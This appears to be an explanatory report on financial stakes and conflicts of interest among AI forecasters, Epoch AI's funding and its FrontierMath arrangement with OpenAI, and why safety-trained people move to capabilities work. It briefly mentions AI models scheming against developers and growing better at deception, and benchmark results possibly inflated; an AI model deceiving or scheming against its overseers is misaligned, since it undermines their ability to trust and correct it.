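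Stakes like these could pay for a lot of research, but they also tie the field's income to the success of a company it is supposed to scrutinise. If a safety group persuaded a government to restrict Anthropic, it might reduce its own donors' wealth. Donors who plan to give everything away would have no selfish reason to object, but they would still have less to give. A group that depends on them may therefore hesitate to push for restrictions, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

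### Founders' shares and an employee's refusal

Mechanize's founders had a different kind of stake. A founder with a hypothetical 20% share would have had $100 million on paper at the company's April 2026 valuation. Aschenbrenner can sell his shares or even bet against AI if he changes his mind, but a founder cannot easily bet against the company he runs. Mechanize gained little from persuading people that AGI was near, and Erdil kept publishing later dates than most of his colleagues in the field. The company sold training environments, so it gained more from the idea that good ones were what AI lacked most. The founders' essays about training data therefore warrant more suspicion than their timelines.

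When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had earned.

His refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity than a profitable investment would be, because he expected it to leave him worse off. But it does not make his forecasts more accurate. He also has a stake in being right, because he has become known for predicting that superintelligence will arrive very soon and would lose influence if it did not. Aschenbrenner, with whom he is easily contrasted, made much the same choice when he left OpenAI.

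### Disclosure and divestment

American law requires large investment managers to publish their holdings every quarter, and reporters learned much of what they know about the fund from these filings. But the filings show only part of a forecaster's interests. As Goldman notes, they leave out short positions and foreign investments. They also leave out private companies, so they did not include the fund's most valuable investment, Anthropic, until it listed its shares. The filings also appear weeks after the date they cover. The fund's holdings at the end of September became public in mid-November, after most of the October fall.

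The filings also leave out personal ties. Roytburg reported that Aschenbrenner was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. An academic journal or government panel would normally expect an adviser on AI policy to disclose such a relationship, though it is not evidence that either of them acted improperly.

Governments have stricter rules for their own experts. The European Union's AI Act creates a panel of scientists to advise on the most capable models. Its members must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. In the United States, federal employees who test AI models generally may not work on matters that affect their own investments, unless an exemption or waiver applies. In practice, many must sell their shares or leave the work to someone else.

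Neither rule applies to people at private organisations such as Epoch AI or METR just because they forecast or evaluate AI, so much depends on the policies those organisations adopt for themselves. Their work can influence investments. 晓静 reports that Aschenbrenner's November letter used METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. An evaluator who saw such results early could make a lot of money by trading on them, which could break insider trading laws if the company's shares were publicly traded.

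Requiring evaluators to sell all their AI shares would remove the temptation, but it could also exclude former employees of AI companies, who often own shares and know the most about the models. Disclosure excludes nobody, but readers must judge how much to discount what they are told. They could do this better if forecasters stated with each forecast roughly how much of their wealth depends on AI, whether they would gain or lose from a pause, and whether they plan to trade soon.

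## Did safety money pay for this, and how did the safety community respond?

Mechanize's founders worked at Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists every donation it received of at least $70,000. Nearly all of the donated money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

### The grants to Epoch

| Date on Epoch's list | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
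| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" about AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support for two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

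The grants made before Mechanize launched in April 2025 total about $13.3 million. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the $4,132,488 grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does, but both dates are before the launch.

Open Philanthropy had safety in mind when it funded Epoch. Its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the first grant under potential risks from advanced AI and describes Epoch as an organisation that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts transformative AI. The description of the 2023 grant adds the economic effects of advanced AI, so Erdil and Besiroglu's research on automation and growth was the kind of work Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund. Neither description mentions slowing AI down or restricts what Epoch's staff may do after they leave.

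These grants went to Epoch, and its list does not show how much of the money went to any one employee. Epoch also received $100,000 from Carl Shulman in 2023, before he worked for Aschenbrenner's fund, and $200,000 from Aschenbrenner in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark.

### What did the money pay for?

Critics have made three charges that are easy to confuse: that a safety grant funded Mechanize, that grants paid for knowledge its founders later used, and that Epoch's research directly helped AI developers.

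There is no evidence that a safety funder gave Mechanize a grant. The backers it announced were private investors. One critic on LessWrong accused the founders of using Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea. When another reader asked for a source, the critic said he meant their salaries at Epoch and agreed that the funder had not knowingly supported the company. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched, but that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. If Epoch still paid them, its donors may have helped support two of the founders during the company's first weeks, though the money could also have come from Epoch's clients.

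The charge about knowledge is much stronger. At Epoch, Mechanize's founders studied what limits AI progress, what automation would do to the economy, and how to write hard problems that a computer can grade. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla mentions pilots of benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, which are close to Mechanize's business. He also writes that Epoch might sell employees the work they did there, at a fair price, if they want to make money from it. When Mechanize launched, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wondered whether it would have to pay for Epoch's benchmarks. Sevilla does not say whether it did.

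A payment of that kind would cover documents and software but not what the founders had learned, which they were free to take anywhere. The price Dina reported from the Google talks suggests that this knowledge became very valuable, and the donors who had helped pay for it had no claim on the proceeds. But the same grants helped train people who went on to work on safety. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming against their developers.

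Epoch concedes that many of its projects may advance AI, including its research on how models improve with scale. Dyos quotes an X user who took the launch of Mechanize as near-confirmation that Epoch's research was "directly feeding into frontier capability work". That inference is weak, because what a few employees do next doesn't show what OpenAI or Google did with a published paper. FrontierMath is better evidence that Epoch helped a developer directly, because OpenAI paid for it and got something other companies did not.

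### The FrontierMath affair

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had access to all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing in January 2025. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

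When Epoch announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say how much of the benchmark OpenAI could see. The extent of OpenAI's access came out in January, after an Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, and many people believed that only Epoch would hold the answers.

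Besiroglu replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have bargained harder for the right to be open. He explained that the contract prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was involved without saying which. Many others heard nothing, although Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell every contributor that a lab was involved.

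The affair also cast doubt on o3's score. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of staging the presentation to look closer to AGI than it was. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One critic urged Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed to the benchmark thought a written promise would be little more reassuring, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen.

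### Did the benchmark speed up AI?

A developer can benefit from a test without training on it. The developer can try twenty versions of a training method, score each resulting model on the test and keep the version that does best. Some commenters thought this was the real harm, because developers do much of their research on small models and need a good measure of which changes help.

FrontierMath would have been a poor tool for that purpose. A small model that solves 1% of 300 problems gets three right, so one more lucky answer would look like a one-third improvement. Even for a model that solves a quarter of them, chance typically moves the score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, so the test would miss most small improvements. It was more useful to developers checking whether the strongest models were getting better at very hard mathematics.

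OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians itself. One commenter estimated the cost of making the benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. Epoch probably saved it some time and trouble, but gave it nothing it could not have bought elsewhere. A defender in the discussion thought that informing the public about AI's progress was worth a small speedup, but agreed that Epoch had handled the matter badly.

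The damage to trust is easier to establish. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI, and would have refused to give a leading developer an exclusive test. Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in its models' results. *bruce's Shortform* summarised the affair on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader complained that OpenAI had already taken funding, talent and good publicity from effective altruism, and asked how much more it would squeeze out.

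OpenAI, not safety donors, paid for those 300 problems, and Nat Friedman, one of Mechanize's backers, had paid for an earlier pilot. But safety donors had supported the organisation whose reputation attracted the mathematicians, and two months after the scandal Open Philanthropy granted $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

### The reaction to Mechanize

Three months after apologising for FrontierMath, Besiroglu launched Mechanize, and many people saw a pattern. Epoch reposted the announcement and wished its departing staff luck. TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) quotes an Epoch director's reaction: "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis."

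The harshest public reply came from Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. She told Besiroglu that his company was doing the opposite of keeping the world safe and added, "You are a traitor." Jeroen W, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, feared another Anthropic, meaning a company founded by people with ties to effective altruism that ends up making AI more capable. He asked the founders to explain in writing why they thought the project was good for the world, proposed a public debate, and urged others not to attack them personally.

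Other critics focused on the plan. Mowshowitz's article on the launch quotes Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety organisation. Aguirre had "huge respect" for the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most labour would be a great loss for most people and feed directly into runaway AI progress. Kulveit compared automating the economy without a way to prevent gradual disempowerment to building superintelligence without a plan for alignment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, at first welcomed the company because he hoped it would make specialised tools instead of general superintelligence. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that an AI able to carry out long projects and coordinate with others was one of the least specialised products he had heard a company pitch.

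Mowshowitz's own critique deals mostly with the interview that Besiroglu and Erdil gave Patel. He accepts that hurrying could make sense if superintelligence is decades away, since training data for office work would then mainly give people better tools. But he thinks superintelligence is near, and he was astonished that Erdil saw the good behaviour of current models as strong evidence against misalignment. He also wrote that he now understood why the founders, given their beliefs, had started the company.

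Marcus Abramovitch, who disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, defended its founders on the forum. He said that Barnett, and to a lesser extent the other two founders, had engaged with arguments about AI risk much more than most people. He also thought people drew too simple a line between capabilities and alignment, since most of the forum's readers presumably used chatbots without considering them very dangerous. He worried far more about the "geniuses in a data center" that leading AI companies were trying to build than about economically useful AI. This is not very reassuring about Mechanize, because it sells its training tasks to those same companies.

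Sevilla also drew criticism, partly because one commenter mistakenly thought he was leaving for Mechanize. He had written that an earlier boom could make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. He said he would not wait 100 years for AI even if that cut the chance of its being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, since everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. Some effective altruists objected that a person with influence over AI should not favour his own family. Others replied that nothing Epoch did could help his relatives without helping everyone else's, so he was only giving priority to people alive today.

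### Did anyone break a promise?

The word "traitor" implies that the founders had once belonged to the AI safety community. Besiroglu denied that they ever had. After talking to him, Ngo replied that his criticism still stood because they had benefited enough from the community, though he now considered them a less typical example. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three founders over several years, said that they had discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to acceleration. He did not feel betrayed, because "we were allies in one context, but no longer".

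Habryka thought they had clearly presented safety as a priority. He cited a comment from three months earlier in which Sevilla said he took AI risks seriously and thought they were worth preparing for. That is fair evidence of how Epoch presented itself, but Sevilla did not join Mechanize, and a person can take a risk seriously and still conclude that it is small. Funders could have learned Barnett and Erdil's views, because Barnett had been publishing his doubts since at least 2024, and the two dismissed many of the standard arguments that AI is dangerous in an Epoch podcast from early 2025.

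A commenter on the forum distinguished betraying a community by breaking a commitment to it, which people on either side can do, from doing something the community considers harmful. By that standard, the case against Epoch over FrontierMath is stronger than the case against the founders over Mechanize. Epoch withheld information that its contributors needed, and admitted it. Nobody has pointed to a promise that the founders broke by starting their company, so the complaint against them depends on whether faster automation is in fact harmful.

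### Proposed remedies

A funder could make its grants conditional on staff not doing capabilities work for, say, two years after they leave. The rule would have delayed Mechanize, but it might also have hindered Hobbhahn, because tests that reveal a model's weaknesses can help its developer fix them and so might count as capabilities work. Courts in California, where Mechanize is based, rarely enforce employees' promises not to compete. Good researchers with offers from AI companies might also refuse to work under such a rule. A funder could instead ask for a share of any later profits, but it would then gain from the acceleration it opposed.

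A forum commenter raised the milder possibility that an organisation whose views have changed should offer to return unspent money. In early 2023 Epoch was raising funds to cover its costs until September 2025, long enough for its views to change. But donors had paid for research on AI trends and received it. Another commenter asked whether the careers organisation 80,000 Hours would also owe refunds for deciding to focus on AI. A refund makes most sense if the recipient made a specific promise, so funders have a reason to get such promises in writing.

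**Review of risky research.** In December 2024 Ngo warned that safety researchers who publish tests of whether AI can do AI research are doing much the same things as someone trying to speed up that research. Reviewers could ask, before publication, whether a benchmark or method would help developers more than the public. But developers already know a great deal about their own models, while governments and voters depend on outsiders for information. Sevilla points out that both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives quickly, rely heavily on Epoch's work. Holding back Epoch's data on computing power would have deprived people trying to regulate AI companies of one of their best sources, with little effect on the companies themselves. Review is easier to justify for a commissioned product such as FrontierMath, where a single developer gets most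 of the benefit.

Participants in the FrontierMath discussion also suggested regularly asking research groups whether they had undisclosed funders, and letting them answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". An organisation bound by a secrecy agreement could then warn its contributors without breaking the agreement. The person who proposed this admitted it would catch only problems people thought to ask about.

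Some people concluded that safety organisations should check more carefully whether applicants share their values. This would not have worked well at Epoch, because people changed their minds while working there. Sevilla says he helped start it to get more evidence about AI risk and became more sceptical as he learned more. He also thinks a variety of opinions helps Epoch work out what will happen. An organisation that hired only people worried about AI would struggle to persuade anyone else that its forecasts were unbiased, and applicants would quickly learn which opinions to hide.

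Critics can impose social sanctions on people who leave for capabilities companies by refusing to work with them or condemning them publicly. One forum commenter wanted the community to stay open to criticism of its assumptions but still condemn people who act too confidently on contrarian views. Social sanctions require no money or contract, and they may also discourage someone tempted mainly by money.

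However, sanctions could make forecasts less honest. Suppose ten researchers study the risk of an AI catastrophe. Six put it at 20% and four at 2%, so the average is 12.8%. If the four keep quiet for fear of losing friends and funding, the published average rises to 20%, and nobody outside the group can tell that anything is missing. Readers who suspect this will start to discount every high estimate, including the sincere ones. Critics could avoid much of this harm if they penalised only concealment, as in the FrontierMath case, and argued with people who merely reached an unpopular conclusion. Jeroen W tried to start such an argument by asking for a written explanation and a debate. The founders later published long defences of their views, which gave their critics much more to answer than the launch announcement had.

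### What changed

Epoch changed its rules on benchmarks, promising to tell all contributors about industry funding and access before they start work and to name each benchmark's funders at release. It also said it would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies access on equal terms. That promise came too late to cover a new, harder set of FrontierMath problems, which OpenAI had also commissioned and no other AI company could see.

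Epoch did not promise to restrict what its staff say or where they go next. Sevilla wrote that Epoch was "not a company incubator" but that he found it natural for employees to leave and start organisations based on very different beliefs about AI. He said Epoch was neutral on whether AI progress is good, and would do work that speeds it up if the main purpose was to inform the public. Donors who want to fund only work that reduces risk can now see clearly that Epoch may not be the right recipient.

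Epoch is also fairly open about its clients, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In 2026 it tested an AI mathematics assistant for DeepMind. Sina reports that Besiroglu has worked at DeepMind since August. There is no sign that this connection affected the results, but a reader would have to combine two sources to notice it.

Coefficient Giving has responded mainly by giving Epoch more money. Since the start of April 2025 it has granted about $34.6 million, more than two and a half times what it had given before. The largest grant, $22.7 million, came in October 2026, a month after news of the completed Google deal. Coefficient Giving evidently still wants Epoch's research, whatever it thinks of Mechanize. Epoch's list does not show whether the new grants had conditions.

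## Why has training in safety and forecasting produced advocates of acceleration?

A funder deciding whether to support another group like Epoch would want to know how often the people it pays go on to speed up AI, and why. A few famous cases can't show how often this happens. Any large field loses some people to the other side through better job offers or changes of mind. People who leave AI safety attract attention because of their background, while an engineer who has always wanted faster AI can found the same kind of company without being called a traitor.

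### How many go into capabilities work?

The best data come from MATS, a training programme formerly called SERI MATS. In 2023, MATS acknowledged that critics had a real concern that such programmes might train people who end up advancing capabilities. A year later it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% worked on alignment, either for an employer or independently, and only one person (1.4%) chose "Working/interning on AI capabilities".

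MATS first reported 7%. It revised this to 1.4% after removing four people: two who had not completed the programme within the period it was studying, and two whose replies had arrived too late for the published statistics. Counting the two late replies would give 4.1%, though MATS thought that figure would be misleading because it left out several other late replies. A few responses can therefore change the figure a lot, and even if the 72 were a random sample, the true share could be anything from almost zero to about 7%.

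The alumni who answered the survey were probably not a random sample, because someone who has left for a capabilities job has less reason to answer a survey from a safety programme. About 85 alumni did not reply. If a fifth of them worked on capabilities, the share of all alumni doing so would be about 11%.

The categories could also hide some capabilities work. MATS explained that people on safety teams at leading AI companies generally chose "alignment/control", although some of their work also makes models more useful. The survey covered jobs, so it would have missed a forecaster at a non-profit who had come to want AI sooner.

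A later estimate of the share working on capabilities is much higher. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, referred to "our alumni" and said that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. MATS says that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures are right, about 10% work on capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey. Better coverage may explain part of the gap, because MATS had said it would look up where each of its alumni worked.

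MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies, but warned that engaged and successful people were the most likely to answer. The results don't show how many alumni have capabilities jobs, because the survey's categories overlap. In one cohort, all 15 respondents were counted as working at AI safety organisations, and 87% of them were also counted as working at leading AI labs.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in the comments on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that he knew of only two startups from the AI safety field that sold data for reinforcement learning, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. A critic replied that selling such data had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more of these startups would appear within a year or two.

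The same critic thought the most obvious founders from AI safety were the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Adding those three labs would barely change Kidd's ratio, but the ratio counts every organisation equally, so OpenAI gets no more weight than a small charity.

### People who came the other way

Some people have moved from building AI to worrying about it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, founded LawZero, a safety non-profit.

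Safety programmes also attract people who might otherwise have had ordinary careers in technology or finance. MATS had 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24, and 21% said that without the programme they might have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then spent a year on AI safety internships. But most technology companies don't build advanced AI, so these examples are little help in estimating how many engineers have given up capabilities work for safety.

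The surveys also do not show whether training makes people more likely to favour speed. Suppose 1% of 2,000 people with safety training end up campaigning for faster AI, compared with 5% of similar people without it. The training would then have cut the number of campaigners among those 2,000 from 100 to 20, even though critics could still name all 20.

### Did the view or the stake come first?

If owning a stake in an AI company or fund changed these people's opinions, the change should have come after they acquired the stake. This can be roughly checked against their public statements.

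| Person | Views before the company or fund | Known stakes | Views afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | About 2023: calls people gradually losing power to AI "very bad". February 2024: asks why so few effective altruists favour faster AI. April 2024: expects alignment to be fairly easy | Mechanize, April 2025 | 2026: wants AI sooner mainly because it could save lives |
| Erdil | November 2023: expects AI to need 40 years to do nearly all remote jobs. Early 2025: expects 30 years, and dismisses many standard arguments for danger | Mechanize, April 2025 | April 2025: wants full automation "as soon as possible". November 2026: expects it by 2040 and thinks it too early to pause |
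| Aschenbrenner | 2019: argues that growth can lower total risk. March 2023: wants urgent alignment work and worries about China | OpenAI equity, after joining in 2023; his fund, June 2024 | June 2024: wants an American AGI project. November 2026: expects superintelligence in 2028 |

Barnett was already arguing against much of the case for caution a year before Mechanize launched, so his stake in the company cannot have caused that change in his views.

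Erdil's record is harder to use as evidence because he wrote mostly about when automation would come rather than whether anyone should hurry it. His clearest early call for speed is the announcement of his own company. His later revisions weaken the case for hurrying, which one would not expect if he were fitting his beliefs to his business.

Aschenbrenner worried about China before he joined OpenAI, but he called for a government project only afterwards, and he attributes the change to what he saw there. Goldman reports that a former colleague remembered him giving a company-wide talk that previewed themes from *Situational Awareness*. He was therefore making at least some of the argument before he launched the fund, though he already had a financial interest in OpenAI.

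This check can miss AI shares that people have never mentioned in public, as well as beliefs adjusted to suit money they only hope to make. The dates count against the idea that founding Mechanize changed Barnett's mind, but they don't rule out that money influenced him or others.

### One forecast, two conclusions

People in AI safety learn that AGI is possible, may come soon and would be enormously valuable. An investor or founder could start from the same beliefs. Goldman points out that *Situational Awareness* compares the arrival of AGI to the first weeks of Covid, when Aschenbrenner saw what was coming and thought all he could do was "buy masks and short the market". The same forecast gave him a reason both to take precautions and to seek a profit.

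Many safety researchers accept that forecast, but few found companies to bring AGI sooner, so the forecast cannot be the whole explanation. Those who advocate acceleration also need a reason to favour speed. Barnett believes AI could save many lives and estimates the danger to be low, while Aschenbrenner fears that China will win the race to AGI.

If safety researchers had an advantage as founders and investors because they believed in AGI early, their share of the people who start AI companies and funds should shrink as others come to take AGI seriously. Few people outside AI safety took it seriously in 2019, but by 2026 anyone could see the demand for AI in Nvidia's revenue.

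Some trainees may also learn the skills without accepting the argument that AI is dangerous. In the discussion of Kidd's essay, his critic claimed that half of the people finishing MATS could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was wrong, but agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who were good at running machine learning experiments, and that mentors cared less about whether they knew AI safety strategy. If the critic is even partly right, some alumni could take capabilities jobs without having changed their minds about the danger.

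### Research that shows what to build

Forecasters study what holds AI back, and removing one of those obstacles may produce a valuable product. On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil said models were bad at carrying out simple plans, and Barnett gave the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. It kept rereading the same content, or could not tell which button led to the next page. Barnett thought a language model could have given a reasonable answer if simply asked where to click.

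Erdil and Barnett thought evolution might explain why such simple tasks were so hard for machines. Erdil estimated that chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computing power, counting improvements in software, to improve from a middling club player's level to a world champion's. This implies that people differ enormously at chess, which suggests that evolution never selected for it. But nearly everyone can assemble IKEA furniture, so evolution has probably refined the abilities this takes, and engineers should expect them to be hard to reproduce. Most jobs also depend on such ordinary abilities.

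Within months, the two co-founded Mechanize to give models the practice they lacked. Aschenbrenner similarly invested in the computing power and electricity he had forecast AI would need.

But Mechanize had many rivals, and Kidd knew of only one other company of this kind that had come out of AI safety. Most of the rivals therefore probably found the same market without a background in AI safety. Knowing what limits AI also isn't a reason to remove the limit, since regulators can use the same research. This explanation works well for what the founders chose to build, but not for why they wanted automation sooner.

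### Who they knew

The founders of both ventures raised money through people they could easily reach, few of whom were safety funders. Goldman reports that Aschenbrenner won a grant at 17 from Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's programme, and wrote for *Works in Progress*, a magazine funded by Stripe. He reportedly met Stripe's Patrick Collison at a dinner in 2021, and connected with Nat Friedman in 2023 after Friedman read one of his blog posts. He therefore knew two of his future backers before he wrote *Situational Awareness*, and was known to people interested in economic growth while still a student.

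Personal connections also matter within AI safety. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a grantmaker's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked to list the four main influences on their careers, 60% included a programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team funded, a quarter included a university group, and 11% included Yudkowsky's writing. According to the essay, people may have thought of the funded programmes because their funder was asking. The survey also can't show what influenced people who had already left the field.

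The same contacts help people start organisations with very different aims, so they don't determine whether a new organisation will speed up AI. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. One of these startups is Workshop Labs, the company of Luke Drago, a critic of Mechanize.

### New evidence or old convictions?

Barnett says that evidence changed his mind, particularly GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions. Kidd, who still works on safety, partly agrees. In The Cognitive Revolution's January 2026 interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that language models had turned out to understand human values, contrary to expectations. But he also said they were getting better at deception, and described himself as "pretty confused".

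Nathan Labenz, who was interviewing him, was surprised that so few people had changed their estimates of the danger, whether they had started out very worried or not worried at all. If the evidence pointed clearly towards safety, more of the worried people should have relaxed. The evidence seems mixed enough that people's earlier beliefs largely determine how they interpret it.

If a thousand people carefully study mixed evidence, some will become less worried and some more worried. Those who become less worried may leave their jobs and attract attention, but the others usually stay, and nobody treats their change of mind as news.

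Other advocates of speed may have liked technology all along. Aschenbrenner was arguing in 2019 that growth leads to safety, and Besiroglu denies that Mechanize's founders ever belonged to the safety community. In his essay, Kidd suggests that people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, while founders have to be willing to gamble. The few people in AI safety who start companies may therefore have differed from their colleagues from the beginning.

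Barnett and Aschenbrenner both urged caution in early writing from 2023, which counts against this explanation. However, Aschenbrenner never had to choose between growth and safety, because in his economic model growth was a way to become safe. He could call for more alignment research in 2023 and for an American race in 2024 without giving up either belief.

### Pay and prestige

Safety programmes try to discourage people who mainly want money. Kidd argues in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that programmes should pay less than technology internships because accepting a lower salary is a costly way of showing one's values. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 in 2023 to support more scholars, and later to $30 after finding that 85% of alumni would accept that.

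This tests whether people will give up a modest amount of money early in their careers. A year of full-time work at $30 an hour pays about $62,000. A founder who owned 20% of Mechanize would have had a stake worth about 1,600 times that on paper in April 2026. Someone who gladly turned down a Google internship at 22 might still find a stake that large hard to refuse.

Some people leave AI safety simply because they need a job. Of the 36 scholars whose training MATS extended in spring 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but 17% had not found work by December.

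Prestige could have a similar effect. Kidd complains in the essay that people in AI safety admire researchers more than founders, while the technology industry admires founders more. A researcher who would rather run a company may get more respect by leaving AI safety. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought training does harm mostly when it puts people in positions that give them incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves.

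If money decided everything, though, Aschenbrenner would probably have signed OpenAI's agreement and kept his equity. People can also care about money without letting it determine their beliefs. The financial explanation would be more convincing if several people had changed their views soon after an investment or a job offer and given no other reason.

### Telling the explanations apart

The alumni data suggest that safety training seldom leads to capabilities work, and Barnett's published views show that his share in Mechanize was not the original cause of his support for acceleration. But the public record cannot show how much new evidence, old convictions and the hope of future wealth each influenced him, because any of them could have led him to write the same essays in 2024. It also cannot show whether Aschenbrenner's experience at OpenAI changed his mind about government or only gave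 him a better argument for a race he already favoured.

MATS could at least find out what its training changes by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place as well as those who got one, since the two groups should be similar to begin with. In 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, and mentors ranked the people who reached the last stage. MATS is recruiting someone to collect better career data, and in the job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, it admits that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be".

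The study would take several years. If 10% of the trained group and 5% of the others went into capabilities work, MATS would need about 430 people in each group, or nearly four cohorts of trainees, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to ask both groups every year how dangerous they thought AI was, whether they wanted it sooner, and how much they stood to gain if it came.
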